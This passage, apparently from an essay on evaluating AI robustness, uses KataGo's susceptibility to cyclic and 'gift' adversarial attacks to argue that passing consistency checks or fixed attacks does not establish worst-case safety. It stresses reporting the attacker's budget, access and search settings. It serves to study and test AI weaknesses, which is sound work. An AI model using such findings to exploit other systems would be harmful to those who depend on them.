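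A model is inconsistent if it gives different answers to questions that should have the same answer, and exploitable if an opponent can choose inputs that reliably make it do badly. A model can be inconsistent without being exploitable. The perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, is as inconsistent as possible because it picks every move at random, but nobody can exploit it. KataGo's 2022 network had nearly the opposite problem. It rated doomed rings as safe in game after game, so the adversary could rely on that mistake. Consistency checks are still useful because they can expose errors when nobody knows the right answer, but a system can pass them all and still lose to an opponent who has found a mistake it makes every time.

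Measuring a system's worst-case performance requires an attacker trained against its final version. KataGo's May 2023 network had learned to beat the original cyclic adversary, but when that adversary was trained further, it won nearly half its games against the same network. A developer who had tested the network only against the original adversary would have concluded that the defence worked.

A report that no attack succeeded means little unless it includes the attacker's budget, both the compute and the number of games or queries. It should also include what access the attacker had, whether the attacker started from an earlier attack, and how much search or reasoning the system used. The amount of search matters because the gift attack on KataGo worked well at 512 visits but poorly above 1,024. Training several attackers independently is likely to reveal more weaknesses than training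 one, because each attacker tends to settle on a single weakness.

Even a test with a large budget can end too soon. The original cyclic adversary stalled for a long time against deep search, and a test that ended during that stall would have made KataGo look much safer than it was.
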